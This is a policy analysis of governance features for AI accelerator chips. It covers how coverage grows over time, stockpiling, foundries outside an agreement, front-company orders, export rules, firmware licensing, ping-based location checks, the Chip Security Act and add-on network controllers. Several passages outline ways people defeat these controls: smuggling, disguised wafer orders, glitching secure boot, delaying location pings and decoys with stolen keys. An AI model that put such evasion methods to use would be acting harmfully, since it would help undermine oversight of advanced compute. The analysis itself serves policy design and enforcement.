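Between late 2022 and late 2024, the Ampere generation's share of Nvidia's installed computing power fell from 87 per cent to 21 per cent because Nvidia sold so many Hopper chips. The total computing power of installed Ampere chips rose by about 11 per cent over the same period, from 7.4 × 10²⁰ to 8.2 × 10²⁰ operations a second, and the chips lost hardly any of their ability to train or run a model.

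The same would happen to chips without a governance feature. If the total computing power of installed chips doubles every nine months and the first dies with the feature ship after three years, the chips without it will by then have 16 times the computing power of everything installed at the start. Three years later they will make up only about 6 per cent of the total, but they will still have 16 times the original computing power, less that of any chips that have failed.

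Longer design times therefore leave more computing power uncovered, which the percentages don't show. Missing one two-year chip generation would multiply the uncovered computing power by about six. If AI tools cut the design cycle from three years to 18 months, the uncovered stock would grow fourfold instead of 16-fold before the first shipment. This may justify starting with a simpler feature and improving it in the next generation, as long as the simpler one isn't trivially easy to defeat.

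Old chips also become more capable in practice, because developers find ways to get the same result with less computation. The falling price of a given level of performance is one sign of this, though estimates of the fall vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reviews estimates that the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on the mathematics test MATH 500 and about threefold a year on another, AIME 2024. A separate estimate is that the price per token falls between tenfold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

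Part of the fall comes from cheaper chips and competition between sellers, neither of which helps someone who already owns the hardware. *The Price of Progress* tries to separate these effects and attributes about a threefold improvement a year to more efficient algorithms. At that rate, the same chips could produce about 27 times as many answers of a given quality after three years.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If training a model takes 10,000 GPUs today, then after three years at the slow rate, a developer could train an equally capable model in the same time with about 370. At the fast rate, one GPU would have enough computing power, though perhaps not enough memory. This range is too wide to plan a replacement schedule around, but even the slow rate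 is a serious problem.

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Barnett points out that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs can run on a cluster of only a few. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer GPU are a year or less behind the frontier.

The shrinking share of old chips helps if a government wants to keep any one developer from getting far ahead, because a project limited to old chips would have less and less computing power compared with its rivals. The share hardly matters if the goal is to prevent anyone from building a model with a certain dangerous ability, because the old chips would come closer every year to being sufficient to build one, even if they made up only 1 per cent of the stock.

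### Buying chips before the deadline

A requirement announced three years ahead also gives buyers three years to stock up. Barnett expects that states anticipating a ban on advanced AI development might stockpile computing power to continue development unmonitored after the ban took effect. A stockpile needn't be large compared with the world's total. At $30,000 each, 100,000 H100s would cost $3 billion before servers and buildings, and would be less than 1 per cent of the global stock, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s.

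Holding idle chips is expensive for a company. If chip prices fell by 30 per cent a year, as Epoch AI usually assumes, a $3 billion stockpile would lose $900 million in the first year. A state that feared falling behind might accept the loss, particularly if it could use the chips in the meantime.

Limited production makes stockpiling harder. CNAS reported in May 2026 that leaders of AI companies consistently named manufacturing capacity for AI chips as the bottleneck. While capacity is limited, a state that wants extra chips mostly has to outbid other buyers, so stockpiling would affect who holds the chips without the feature more than how many exist. That could still be dangerous if the chips moved from cloud companies that cooperate with regulators to a government that doesn't.

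The last year before the deadline would matter most because, with a nine-month doubling time, chips made in those 12 months would provide 60 per cent of the uncovered stock's computing power. Governments could limit how many of these chips went to any one buyer, or record where they went. Barnett argues that tracking new production is much easier than finding chips already sold. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power.

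The deadline should also apply to the date the foundry prints a die, because a rule based on the date of sale would let a designer stockpile old dies and package them later. Inspectors could check the foundry's records against the number of wafers it had processed, but they would have to start before the deadline to know how many old dies existed.

Governments could avoid much of the wait by requiring the feature before they need it. CNAS proposed in 2024 that governments first put security features in the most powerful chips and decide later when to use them. To encourage designers to start before a mandate, it suggested that the US government promise them access to export markets if they built the features. With Petrie's blocks, the authoriser could sign licences for every owner until a treaty took effect. Buyers would still know which chips had the blocks and might hoard the last ones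 without them, but the stock of covered chips would grow while governments negotiated.

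## Which AI chips come from foundries outside an agreement?

A foundry outside an agreement can keep making dies without the governance feature, so replacing old chips never brings full coverage. If every foundry outside mainland China took part, those in mainland China would still be making roughly 3 to 5 per cent of the world's new AI computing power in late 2026. However, Chinese designers now supply most of the accelerators sold openly in China, and their foundries are expanding.

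### Who makes the dies

Most figures are by designer, because designers sell the chips and report the revenue, so a foundry's share has to be worked out. Epoch AI counts in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of AI chip sales, gives totals for the last quarter of 2025: 2.96 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia, 976,000 for Google, 226,000 for AMD, 221,000 for Amazon and 132,000 for Huawei.

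TSMC makes the main compute dies for the first four, which together had 97 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) say in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic, the class of chip that includes accelerator dies. The chart leaves out smaller designers, some of them Chinese, so TSMC's true share is probably a little lower.

Samsung and Intel also have leading-edge factories, but neither makes the main dies for the best-selling data-centre accelerators. Samsung has a contract to make Tesla's AI6 chip in Texas, and TSMC made Intel's Gaudi 3 accelerator. An agreement would still need to include both Samsung and Intel, because a designer who wanted to avoid the feature could otherwise move to one of them and lose much less performance than at a Chinese foundry.

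Figures on who owns AI chips don't show which foundries made them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that five US cloud companies own over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, but most of their dies came from Taiwan. Smuggled Nvidia chips provided about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. TSMC made those chips too, so any governance feature built into Nvidia's dies would also have been in the smuggled chips.

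### What Chinese foundries can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 of its Ascend accelerators in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia sold 4.5 million accelerators in 2025 and is estimated to sell 5.9 million in 2026. Huawei would therefore make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, but they would provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power (880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million), or 6 per cent at the extreme end of Epoch AI's ranges.

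If Nvidia's share of the world total is still about 65 per cent, the total for 2026 is about 35 million H100-equivalents and Huawei's share is 2.5 per cent. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80 per cent of the AI computing power that Chinese designers produce. Chinese designers together would then produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 3 per cent of the world total. Epoch AI's ranges usually extend about 1.5-fold above and below the central estimate, so China's share could be close to 5 per cent.

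Some of this computing power comes from foundries outside China. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found TSMC dies in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025. Epoch expects Huawei to make 430,000 more 910Cs in 2026, along with 1.07 million chips of the newer 950 generation, which relies much more on SMIC. The 950s equal about 540,000 H100s in computing power, and the 910Cs about 340,000. SMIC's contribution to Huawei's 2026 output is therefore between 540,000 and 880,000 H100-equivalents, depending on who made the dies in that year's 910Cs.

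That uncertainty should soon disappear. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's stock of TSMC dies to run out within nine months, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use it up in 2026. After that, nearly every new Ascend will need a die from a Chinese foundry.

Estimates of how many advanced wafers those foundries can process differ by a factor of three. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) relays a Nikkei report that China was making fewer than 20,000 7nm and 5nm wafers in February, presumably per month. SemiAnalysis put SMIC alone at 60,000 a month in 2026 and called that conservative. SMIC's results don't show which estimate is closer because they combine old and new generations. *中芯国际2026年第三季度业绩成色如何？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site ifeng, states that SMIC used 97.3 per cent of its total capacity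 in the third quarter, up from 93.7 per cent in the second.

Even the lower capacity estimate looks like enough for Huawei's current output. A wafer fits about 140 dies of the 950's size, roughly 400 square millimetres, and each chip uses two. If only one die in five worked, a wafer would yield about 14 chips, and making 1.07 million chips a year would take some 6,200 wafers a month. Huawei's phones also use this capacity, but a good deal would still be left over.

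Memory is the tighter limit. Leading accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the compute die in the package. US export controls cut China off from the main foreign suppliers, and Chinese companies are only starting to make HBM in quantity. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million accelerators in 2026 will use HBM made in China, while half will use a slower kind of memory and the rest will use stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

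Other Chinese plants are joining SMIC. The heise online article *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* says the Hua Hong Group may reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei is building its own factories, and export controls don't apply to all of them.

| Foundry | Accelerator dies | Estimated output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon | About 34 million H100-equivalents, 23 million of them for Nvidia |
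| Samsung and Intel | Few so far | Unknown, but small compared with TSMC's |
| SMIC | Huawei's Ascend 950 and some of its older chips | 0.5 to 0.9 million H100-equivalents for Huawei |
| Hua Hong | Unknown | Several thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of the year, for all uses |
| Huawei-linked plants | Unknown | Unknown |

The last two rows would be the most troublesome for an agreement that included China, because inspectors would need access to several new plants as well as SMIC's.

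### The market inside China

In autumn 2026, Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said that Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in China, according to the data Huawei could collect. He gave no market share and didn't explain how Huawei had counted. *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that he also said Ascend was far from meeting domestic demand and urged suppliers to work faster and make more. Huawei had no plans for a full expansion abroad. DIGITIMES (2026) also carried the claims about Nvidia and unmet demand.

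Other evidence of a shortage is easier to check. Liang (2026) reported in August, in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, that buyers had taken all the available 910Cs and that domestic chips still couldn't fully replace Nvidia's H200. Huxiu relays a Reuters report that price quotes for the 950DT, the version with faster memory, had risen 20 to 50 per cent in two months. The Straits Times reports in *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of them in one data centre. That would be at least half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

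Analysts agree with Xu about the direction. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, reports a TrendForce forecast for China's AI server market. Domestic chip suppliers would have 56 per cent of the market in 2026, up from 46 per cent in 2025. The share of chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves would rise from 20 to 23 per cent, and the foreign share would fall from 34 to 21 per cent.

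These shares are counted by supplier, not by foundry, and a Chinese designer's die can come from a foreign foundry, as Huawei's did. They also don't measure computing power, which would give Nvidia's stronger chips more weight, and they probably leave out smuggled chips. Still, judging by these shares, a requirement limited to foundries outside China would reach perhaps a fifth of the accelerators sold openly there, even if it reached 95 per cent or more of new computing power worldwide. The worldwide figure is the relevant one for a government worried about AI companies in general, while the figure for China is more relevant if its main worry is a Chinese state project.

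### Dies for a disguised customer

A participating foundry can also make dies without the feature by mistake. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million worth of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC in 2024 through another company, Sophgo. CSIS reports an allegation that Huawei obtained more than 2 million dies through front companies, which is consistent with that figure. At a typical price of around $10,000 per wafer, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers, each with room for about 80 dies of 665 square millimetres, the size used in Huawei's 910C. Two million working dies would mean that half were good, which is plausible for such a large die.

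A 910C uses two dies, so the disguised order supplied enough for a million accelerators, or roughly 790,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 90 per cent of the computing power Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued its foundry due diligence rule. The rule presumes that any logic chip from the 16/14-nanometre generation or a newer one is a controlled data-centre accelerator, so the foundry needs a licence to export it wherever such accelerators need one. The foundry can overcome the presumption by showing that the chip's designer is on a list of approved companies or belongs to a wider group of authorised ones. The presumption can also be overcome by confirming that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The foundry can confirm this itself if it packages the die outside China and other restricted countries,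 or an approved packaging company can confirm it.

The transistor count is estimated from the die's area and the density of the manufacturing process, so nobody has to inspect the circuit. The rule counts everything in the package because a designer could otherwise split one large accelerator into several small dies and join them later. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Foundries must also report to the bureau on the customers they serve under the looser "authorised" status.

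The rule would probably have stopped the Sophgo order. A 665-square-millimetre die at TSMC's 7-nanometre density has about 60 billion transistors, twice the limit, and Sophgo, as a Chinese company, wouldn't have qualified as an authorised designer. A front company in an allied country would have had a better chance of getting the chips made. Until April 2026, the rule automatically authorised designers headquartered in Taiwan or one of many allied countries, unless they had a parent company in a restricted country. After that, it was set to require them to apply for approval. The bureau kept the rule when it abandoned the broader AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, and the rule is probably still in force.

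The rule doesn't check what a circuit does, so it wouldn't reveal whether a die has a governance feature. But its presumption would work well in a mandate. A participating foundry could treat every large die from an advanced process as an accelerator and refuse to print it without the feature unless the customer proved it was something else. This would burden companies that make large chips for network switches or ordinary servers, but they are few enough, and their products distinctive enough, for a regulator to examine each design.

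### Chips below the legal definition

A mandate also has to define an accelerator, and designers can design chips that fall just short of the definition. US export rules use total processing performance, which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 scores about 15,800. One of the thresholds in the October 2023 rules was 2,400, and Nvidia's H20, designed for sale in China, scored 2,368.

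By that measure, the H20 is worth only about 0.15 H100-equivalents, so matching the arithmetic of 10,000 H100s would take about 67,000 H20s. But the H20 can exchange 4 terabytes a second with its memory, more than an H100 can. Memory speed often matters more than arithmetic when a chip is producing a model's answers, so the H20 was much better for running models than its score suggested. The US government began requiring an export licence for it in April 2025, despite its low score.

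A governance mandate that defined AI chips by arithmetic performance alone would leave the same gap, and adding memory speed to the definition would close part of it. The transistor limits in the due diligence rule have a related weakness, since by 2029 a chip with half as many transistors as an H100 could pass if it had no HBM. Such chips can be useful, as shown by Huawei's 950PR, which has slower memory and is meant for prefill, the stage when a model reads the prompt.

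Owners can also connect many weak chips. Huawei's newest systems are meant to link 8,192 accelerators at high speed, partly to make up for each one's weakness. The links become congested when distant chips exchange a lot of data, which hurts training in particular. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, couldn't complete a run, and went back to Nvidia's.

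A low threshold seems best, since the feature would take up very little of a die, but it would widen the mandate. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors from their analysis, and leave to further research whether these could be used to break an agreement. Covering gaming graphics cards would add millions of owners who have no reason to expect a governance feature in their computers. The rules would also no longer exempt nearly all other electronics.

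### How an outside share limits coverage

Suppose participating foundries make a constant share p of new computing power. With f again standing for the share of the installed stock made since the feature first shipped, coverage is:

coverage = p × f

With p = 0.9, the earlier results of 81 and 50 per cent become 73 and 45 per cent. f can approach 1 but not exceed it, so coverage cannot exceed p. Once most old chips have left the total, waiting longer barely raises coverage.

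The amount of uncovered computing power follows from the same assumptions. If S₀ is the stock when the feature first ships and S is the stock later, then:

uncovered = S₀ + (1 − p) × (S − S₀)

The first term is the old stock, which stays constant if no chips fail. The second grows as the world produces more chips. The table assumes that the stock doubles every nine months and sets S₀ at 1.

| Time since the first dies shipped | Total stock | Coverage, p = 0.97 | Uncovered, p = 0.97 | Coverage, p = 0.9 | Uncovered, p = 0.9 |
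|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5 | 58% | 1.05 | 54% | 1.15 |
| 2 years | 6.3 | 82% | 1.2 | 76% | 1.5 |
| 3 years | 16 | 91% | 1.5 | 84% | 2.5 |
| 5 years | 102 | 96% | 4.0 | 89% | 11 |

With p = 0.9, coverage is fairly high after five years, but there is 11 times as much uncovered computing power as on the day the feature shipped. Nearly all of it is in new chips, so finding and registering old accelerators, or waiting for them to wear out, would address little of it.

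The share won't be constant. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, its output would reach about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's. Smuggled or slower memory would increase that output, but p would probably stay above 0.95 for the next two years.

Estimates for 2030 are much less certain. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. If Nvidia's output stayed at its projected 2028 level of nearly 100 million, and the other designers kept their present size relative to Nvidia, Huawei would make 7 to 11 per cent of the world total. Other Chinese designers would add more. A p of 0.9 is therefore a reasonable pessimistic assumption for 2030. The value would be higher if Nvidia kept growing, and lower if a treaty capped production at participating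 foundries while the others kept expanding.

### Would a mandate drive buyers away?

The requirement could itself reduce p by giving buyers a reason to prefer chips from other foundries. China has already objected to less extensive proposals. In July 2025, soon after the US government said it would let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in the chip, citing calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches.

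With Petrie's security blocks on the die, Nvidia could no longer give that answer. A chip that stops unless a foreign authoriser keeps signing licences is very close to what the regulator alleged. That would give Chinese buyers, and a government advising them, good reason to reject the chip.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, blames export controls for a similar loss. In *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), an Associated Press story, he says the company had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls and that its Chinese competitors have since become "giants". He has an obvious interest in looser rules, but the mechanism he describes is real, because customers who change suppliers also write software for the new chips. In September 2026, DeepSeek released tools that let developers use the same programming interface on Nvidia and Ascend hardware, which makes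 it easier for the next customer to switch.

Much of that damage has already happened, so a mandate would put fewer Chinese sales at risk. Huxiu reports that H200 sales to China under US licences brought in less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter ending in July 2026. One reason, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*, is that Beijing reportedly told Chinese companies to use Nvidia chips only in their operations abroad, while US rules required chips ordered by Chinese customers to stay in China. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, cites industry observers who call the shift to domestic chips irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls. A state newspaper would be expected to print that view, but the sales figures are consistent with it.

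The argument that strict controls speed up Chinese production also combines two kinds of control with different effects. Restrictions on finished chips increase demand for Huawei's products, while restrictions on memory and manufacturing equipment reduce its supply, which is the current limit. A mandate that sent more buyers to Huawei would therefore mostly lengthen its waiting list and raise prices. Those higher prices would pay for new factories, so output would rise later.

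Epoch AI doubts that Huawei could get around the memory limit by smuggling. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese companies could supply, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

Buyers outside China have fewer chips to switch to and less reason to switch. Huawei's 950DT has about half the 8-bit arithmetic performance of the H100, a chip from 2022. Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950DT at 4-bit arithmetic, for perhaps twice the price. SMIC's process fits about half as many transistors as TSMC's into the same area, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

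The gap is smaller for running models than for training them. On Epoch AI's assumed prices, Nvidia's B300 and Huawei's 950DT offer the same memory speed per dollar. A company in a third country that only wanted to run models, and objected to foreign control over its chips, might well choose Huawei if it could get the chips. The Straits Times reports that Huawei is exploring markets including Malaysia and Egypt, and that Beijing backs a campaign to export Chinese technology. Chipmakers under a mandate would therefore probably lose customers who run models before those who train the largest ones.

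Someone could also build a secret foundry to make chips without the feature. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this isn't feasible today for frontier AI chips, because the factories are too large and complex. They expect this barrier to hold in the coming years but to weaken as the computing power needed for dangerous AI falls, since simpler factories would then be enough. They offer no data on how large or visible such a plant would be, but their reasoning is consistent with the fact that few companies have managed to build one even openly. All the most advanced factories depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

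SMIC, however, isn't secret and already makes accelerator dies without those machines. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any foundry that inspectors can't track, which would require the host country's consent or the means to force a halt. They also count only three HBM producers, in South Korea and the United States, while Epoch AI's estimates include growing output from two Chinese companies.

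According to the Nikkei report, China aims to raise its advanced chip output to 100,000 wafers within one or two years, and some sources mention another 500,000 by 2030. If the first target is monthly, half the dies worked and every wafer went to chips like the 950, that would be enough for about 43 million accelerators a year, with nearly as much combined computing power as everything Nvidia will sell in 2026. Actual output should be far lower, because some wafers will go to phone chips and the memory shortage will limit how many accelerators can be made from the rest. But Chinese foundries could have the capacity to increase output quickly once the shortage eases.

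Ansari warns that the period in which a few companies dominate chip manufacturing is getting shorter, while chips with governance features would take years to develop and spread. According to published estimates, these chips would replace the old ones between 2030 and 2034, when Chinese foundries could also start to matter globally.

The effect of a mandate on p therefore depends heavily on who controls the licences. A feature that only Washington could authorise would confirm the suspicion behind the H20 summons and help Huawei sell abroad. If an agreement gave China a share in the signing key and gave inspectors access to SMIC, SMIC's dies would carry the feature too, and p would be close to 1.

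## What could cover the chips that lack the feature?

Accelerators made before the governance circuit is introduced would lack it, as would those made later by foundries outside the agreement. The older chips would be by far the larger group at first. Chips from outside foundries, now perhaps 3 to 5 per cent of new computing power, would matter more over time. The options for covering either group depend mostly on who is willing to help. A designer can change the firmware of chips it has already sold. Without the designer's help, a regulator can add a device to the server or monitor the building that houses it.

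| Measure | Old chips, with the designer's help | Old chips, without it | Chips from outside foundries | Can it stop forbidden work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licences | Yes, once the owner installs the update | No | Only if their designer takes part | Yes |
| Location checks | Yes, if the chip holds a signing key | No | Only if their designer takes part | No |
| Added network controller | Yes | Yes, at sites that inspectors can enter | Yes, at sites that inspectors can enter | It can limit the size of a cluster |
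| Monitoring of the building | Yes, once someone has found it | Yes, once someone has found it | Yes, once someone has found it | Inspectors can have the power cut |

### Firmware that the designer signs

With secure boot, an accelerator's root of trust checks each firmware file against the designer's public key and blocks any file without a valid signature. This prevents both owners and regulators from loading their own firmware. An H100 wouldn't run a treaty body's licensing program, for example, until Nvidia signed it. Nvidia would also have to help write the program, because outsiders don't know enough about the chip's internal workings.

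If the chip's designer agreed, a firmware update could add Petrie's 2024 licensing scheme, in which the firmware counts clock cycles and halts the chip when it has used up its allowance. Petrie estimated that the scheme would take months to build, and every chip of the same model could use the same update file.

Getting owners to install the update is harder. A chip in service already has older firmware with a valid signature, and it will keep running that firmware if the owner ignores the update. Rollback protection, which Petrie and Aarne describe, helps only after the owner installs the update. The update can raise a version number in the chip's secure memory, and from then on the chip rejects any older firmware.

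A chip designer could push owners to update by making its new drivers and software libraries require the new firmware. A cloud company that depends on Nvidia's support would probably comply, and a regulator could use attestation to check which firmware version each chip was running. Buyers of smuggled chips would have no reason to install the update, and neither would a government that had decided to break the treaty.

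An installed update is also easier to defeat than thousands of circuits on the die. According to Petrie and Aarne, the most common physical attack on secure boot is to load altered firmware and glitch the chip as it checks the signature. Designers can defend against this by repeating the check, but chips already sold can use only the defences their hardware allows.

Huawei would have to sign the firmware for its accelerators, so firmware could cover them only under an agreement that included China.

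### Checking where a chip is

Location checks require less of the firmware than licensing does, and governments are closer to using them. In a ping-based check, a trusted "landmark" server measures how long a chip takes to send back a reply signed with the chip's own key. The response time gives a maximum distance between the chip and the server. In AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), Petrie says Nvidia's public documents indicate that the key is already on the die. If so, Nvidia would only need to issue firmware that lets the chip communicate with landmark servers.

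Suppose a data centre in Malaysia buys a chip and there is a landmark in Singapore. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so even at the speed of light a signal would take about 13 milliseconds to get there and back. A reply within 5 milliseconds rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland, although the chip could still be anywhere within 750 kilometres of Singapore. With several landmarks, the verifier can draw a circle around each one and see where the circles overlap.

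An owner who delays the replies makes those circles bigger, perhaps big enough to cover the globe. AI Frontiers suggests that such a vague result would itself look suspicious. That seems right for one slow chip in a data centre where the others reply promptly. If a whole site replied slowly, the regulator would have to find out whether the cause was a bad connection or a deliberate delay, probably by sending an inspector.

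*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), judges each method by whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. According to Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with one of the researchers, only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. Inspections by mail or video, inventory software, satellite positioning and estimates based on network connections all fell short on security. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. They still want inspectors to follow up leads from the pings.

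CSET describes the cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial". *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), had earlier estimated that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. But Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The two estimates are hard to reconcile unless the cheaper system used far fewer servers or borrowed existing ones, as a demonstration on H100s did. Even $12.5 million is only the price of about 400 H100s. Investigating the chips that fail to respond could easily cost more than the servers.

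CSET concludes that pings would help enforcement by generating leads and raising smugglers' costs, but says their shortcomings have received too little attention. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports CSET's estimate that pings are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which isn't enough to tell neighbouring data centres apart. Even that accuracy requires precise timing, because a signal in optical fibre travels 20 miles and back in about a third of a millisecond.

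Pings also can't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent GPUs in Malaysia over the internet, and those GPUs will pass every location check. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that pings also reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. This is a serious gap because smugglers often divert chips before anyone installs them. The regulator would learn of the diversion only when a chip failed to appear at its declared site. A decoy with a stolen key could also answer pings in a chip's place.

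CSET recommends letting companies choose their own method at first, and possibly requiring a single method after a trial period. It also recommends that one body know where every chip should be, even after several resales. To avoid conflicts of interest, a certified third party would run the servers.

Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that on 30 November Nvidia said it would require its own location-checking tool at "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States. Nvidia gave no start date. The tool already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, about 1 per cent of the number Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold in 2025 and 2026. Because Nvidia also sells the chips, the arrangement has the conflict of interest that CSET wants to avoid.

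According to Voltgrid News, the tool relies on signed attestation that works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, which leaves out the H100 and everything older. The H100 demonstration suggests that Nvidia could extend the checks at least one generation back.

A chip that passes a location check can still run any workload, so pings replace only one of the functions a circuit on the die could perform. Under a treaty, they would mainly help keep a register of old chips up to date, so that inspectors knew which sites to visit.

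### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check on advanced AI chips exported from the United States. Senator Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the revised text, which would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

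Under the bill, the mechanism could be "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled", or physical. Pings and periodic audits at the buyer's site would both qualify. For data centres with no outside connection, a US company that kept secure control of the chips could certify their location. The department would choose among these options, but only from techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill became law, which rules out a circuit that designers have yet to develop.

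The department would have two years to assess stronger, "enhanced" mechanisms and could then take up to two more years to require them. If the bill became law in December 2026, the requirement might not arrive until the end of 2030. A designer who waited for it and then needed three years would ship the first chips in late 2033, about two years later than CSIS's account of the bill implied.

Even an enhanced mechanism probably couldn't be a licensing circuit. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for it, quotes a clause saying that the Act may not be interpreted as requiring mechanisms that might hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The group also says the Act forbids kill switches, but the words it quotes don't stop Nvidia from adding security blocks by choice. The clause also seems to prevent the Act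 from being used to require throttling, which CSIS had listed among the mechanisms the government could mandate later.

No US law requires a new circuit on the compute die, and no other country appears to have such a law. The Chip Security Act wouldn't require one at first, because companies could comply using existing chips.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review in a November interview that the reaction of Nvidia's representatives in private technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing (relayed in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia didn't respond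 to the magazine's request for confirmation.

Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account is not neutral, but Nvidia's public conduct supports it. In 2025 the company acknowledged that it could develop software to report a chip's location, and it now plans to require some customers to use such a tool. It is fairer to call these checks untested than infeasible, because nobody has run them on millions of chips whose owners might be trying to cheat.

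Nvidia has also changed its position on whether its chips are being smuggled. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smuggling was taking place, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

The bill had not become law by the end of November 2026. It was one of three chip-security bills that negotiators were considering for the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Rehman expected the final text in December. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. This requirement would be much closer to the licensing described in earlier sections, although firmware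 could probably meet it.

### Adding a guarantee processor to existing servers

If the designer won't sign new firmware, the regulator has to work from outside the chip. The flexHEG report by Petrie and Aarne proposes replacing the network interface controller, the component that connects a server's accelerators to the rest of the data centre. The new controller would route all traffic to and from other servers through a built-in guarantee processor, which could read the traffic or hold it back. The processor might also be able to read the accelerators' memory directly, since modern controllers can.

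Data-centre companies already replace this part. Amazon fits its own controllers to Nvidia's NVL72 racks, and it uses similar cards, called Nitro, to keep its cloud customers' work separate. Nvidia makes some of the standard controllers itself, so a regulator without Nvidia's help might find it easier to replace them than to reprogram them. But large cloud companies have their own network hardware and protocols, and Petrie and Aarne expect that changing these would be possible but costly.

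The guarantee processors could control which accelerators work together by encrypting the traffic between them:

1. The operator declares which machines need to exchange data.
2. Each guarantee processor asks an outside authority for permission to send data to the machines on its list. If the authority agrees, it returns an approval and the receivers' public keys.
3. The guarantee processor generates a random session key, encrypts it with each receiver's public key and sends it to them.
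4. The receivers decrypt the session key and can check that the authority approved the sender.
5. The controllers use the session keys to encrypt everything they send, so a machine outside the approved group can't read it.

The authority could use this procedure to limit the number of accelerators in a cluster without seeing the model or its data. In another version, each guarantee processor looks up the public keys in a local table, so the operator doesn't have to report each new cluster.

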